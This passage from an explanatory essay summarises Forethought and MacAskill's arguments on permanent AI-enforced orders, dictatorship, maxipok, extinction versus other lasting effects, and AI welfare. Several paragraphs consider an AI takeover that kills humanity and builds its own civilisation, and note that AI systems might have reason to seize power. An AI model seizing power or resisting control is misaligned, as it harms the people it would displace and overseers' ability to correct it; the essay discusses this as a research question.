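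If they did choose well, the benefits could be enormous. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, who are free to choose among many cultures and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and nature on Earth has recovered. If the world kept changing, such a society could lose all this to one invasion or one bad election. In a stable order, AI enforcers could protect it, and its members could plan centuries ahead.

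Someone who seizes power is less likely to create this. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill expects that future world dictators would be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might, for example, torture their enemies for entertainment. If 1% of people would enjoy torturing their enemies, and such people were ten times as likely as others to win absolute power, about 9% of dictators would be torturers. The true numbers are unknown, but even a 9% chance would be a terrible risk if the dictator then ruled for a million years.

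A more hopeful argument is that dictators would run out of selfish things to buy. One person can use only so many palaces, so a ruler who owned a galaxy and had even a slight wish to do good might spend nearly all of it on others. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. A ruler might want to live as long as possible or collect as many stars as possible, and such wishes have no natural limit. A ruler who sincerely wanted to do good might have mistaken ideals and fill the galaxy with temples. And a ruler who suspected that moral arguments would be persuasive could avoid hearing them.

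That last possibility would end one of the main sources of moral progress, because people often improve their views when others challenge them. If a permanent order had begun in 1750, slavery might still be legal, because many of the people who drafted the rules would have considered it normal. The founders of a permanent order today would probably make errors of their own that they couldn't list in advance.

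People living under such an order might not object to it. MacAskill expects that a dictator who could choose the preferences of each new generation would make citizens who sincerely supported the regime, and so would not need to watch them. This is a serious problem for Goldstein and Salib's preference-based measure of welfare, because a ruler could score perfectly on it by creating people who wanted exactly what they were given. Someone who thinks that friendship, knowledge or freedom is good in itself would consider the same society a disaster.

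### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates in the same essay that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures uncertainty as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and both are equally likely today. The variance is then 2,500. To cut it by a third, the events of this century would have to raise the probability of one outcome to about 79%. An observer in 2100 could then predict the outcome fairly well, but would still be wrong about one time in five.

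MacAskill attributes most of this reduction to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as the creation of AI-enforced institutions or the division of the stars. The estimate is his personal judgement and isn't based on a calculation. It also describes how much will be settled, which is different from how much anyone can improve, since people might know that a treaty would shape the next million years without knowing whether it would make those years better or worse.

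Many people who care about the distant future doubt that anything except extinction will have such lasting effects. They expect other effects to fade, as most effects of ancient wars and laws seem to have done. If the benefit of a reform halves every century, its total benefit equals only about 144 years at full strength, however long civilisation lasts. But if there is even a 1% chance that AI enforcers will preserve the reform for a million years, that chance adds an expected 10,000 years at full strength. To defend their view, the doubters therefore have to show not only that effects usually fade, but also that none of the mechanisms for a lasting order has a realistic chance of working.

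MacAskill also doubts that extinction is such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, there might be a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations were about as good as ours, preventing human extinction matters perhaps 75% less for the distant future than it seems to. Preventing it would still save everyone alive at the time. The estimate is also uncertain, because nobody knows how often intelligence evolves.

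The case of an AI takeover is similar, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who calls this bad for the long term must believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill asks why someone who can make that judgement should refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. A critic could answer that two human governments are much more alike than a human civilisation and an AI one, so it is harder to predict which government would do better over a million years.

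### Whether preventing extinction should come first

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi reject it in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises. They imagine that terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make civilisation permanently more authoritarian and 5% less valuable. Someone following maxipok would accept this government, even though refusing it has the higher expected value. If a future in which people survive without the government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95.

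The answer assumes the danger lasts only one century. If the same 1% risk returned every century, the chance of surviving without the world government would fall below 95% after six centuries. If most of the future's value lay beyond that point, the world government would be the better choice. So people need some idea of how long the danger would last without a world government before they accept a permanent loss of freedom for safety.

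Maxipok would work well if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, because the only large gains would come from moving from the first group to the second. Futures might split this way if every reasonably good society kept improving until it was close to ideal, but a permanent dictator might never want to improve society. They might also split this way if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than almost any other. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open whether the best use is that much better, but argues that different groups could divide the stars. If a group that wanted the best use held 40% of them, the future would be worth at least 40% of the maximum, so it would not have to be either nearly worthless or nearly ideal.

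Another possible defence is that there is a limit to how good a future can be. Most people wouldn't give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction, which suggests that the utopia is already fairly close to that limit. But it's much harder to believe that suffering has a limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If happiness is limited and suffering isn't, a tiny chance of suffering on the scale of the universe could outweigh all the good in a likely utopia. Reducing the risk of extinction might then make the future worse on average, unless people also found a way to prevent the worst outcomes.

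### Whose welfare counts

If only humans matter, a permanent order that served ten billion people well would be a success, even if it ran on the forced labour of a trillion AI systems. If those systems' welfare mattered as much as ours, the same order could be one of the worst in history, because humans would be only about 1% of the population. Similarly, if only humans matter, an AI takeover that killed all humans would leave nothing of value in the universe. If AI systems can be happy, some value might remain, though this would do nothing for the people killed.

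Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue in *AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment* that it would be extremely hard to protect people from AI systems while also treating those systems well, if they deserve moral consideration. Control might require designing them to want whatever their owners want, or shutting them down when they disobey. A permanent order that relied on AI enforcers would make any wrong done to them permanent. For this reason, Forethought thinks early decisions about AI rights should be explicitly temporary. It suggests that in the meantime AI systems could have some protection against mistreatment and a right to be paid for their work, which would also give them less reason to seize power.

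How much survival matters also depends on how hard it is to create a very good future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calculates the value of the future by multiplying the chance that people survive by how good the future would be if they did, as a share of the best possible future. In one illustration, an 80% chance of survival and a future that achieves 10% of its potential give an expected value of 8% of the maximum. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 10%. Making the future as good as possible, with no change in the risk, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. If nearly every surviving society would achieve 90% of its potential, removing the risk would instead gain about twice as much as making the future as good as possible.

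These figures measure how much there is to gain, but not how hard it would be to achieve. People know how to make a laboratory safer but not how to build a near-perfect civilisation. They may still reach a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Whether people would aim for the best future in the same way depends on how many of them want it and whether they agree on what it is.

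*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible one might still contain far more joy and freedom than the world has today. People who compare futures with the best possible one therefore have a strong reason to avoid any permanent order until much more is known, while those who compare them with life today have more reason to accept a decent order as soon as one is available, since waiting also risks extinction or tyranny.
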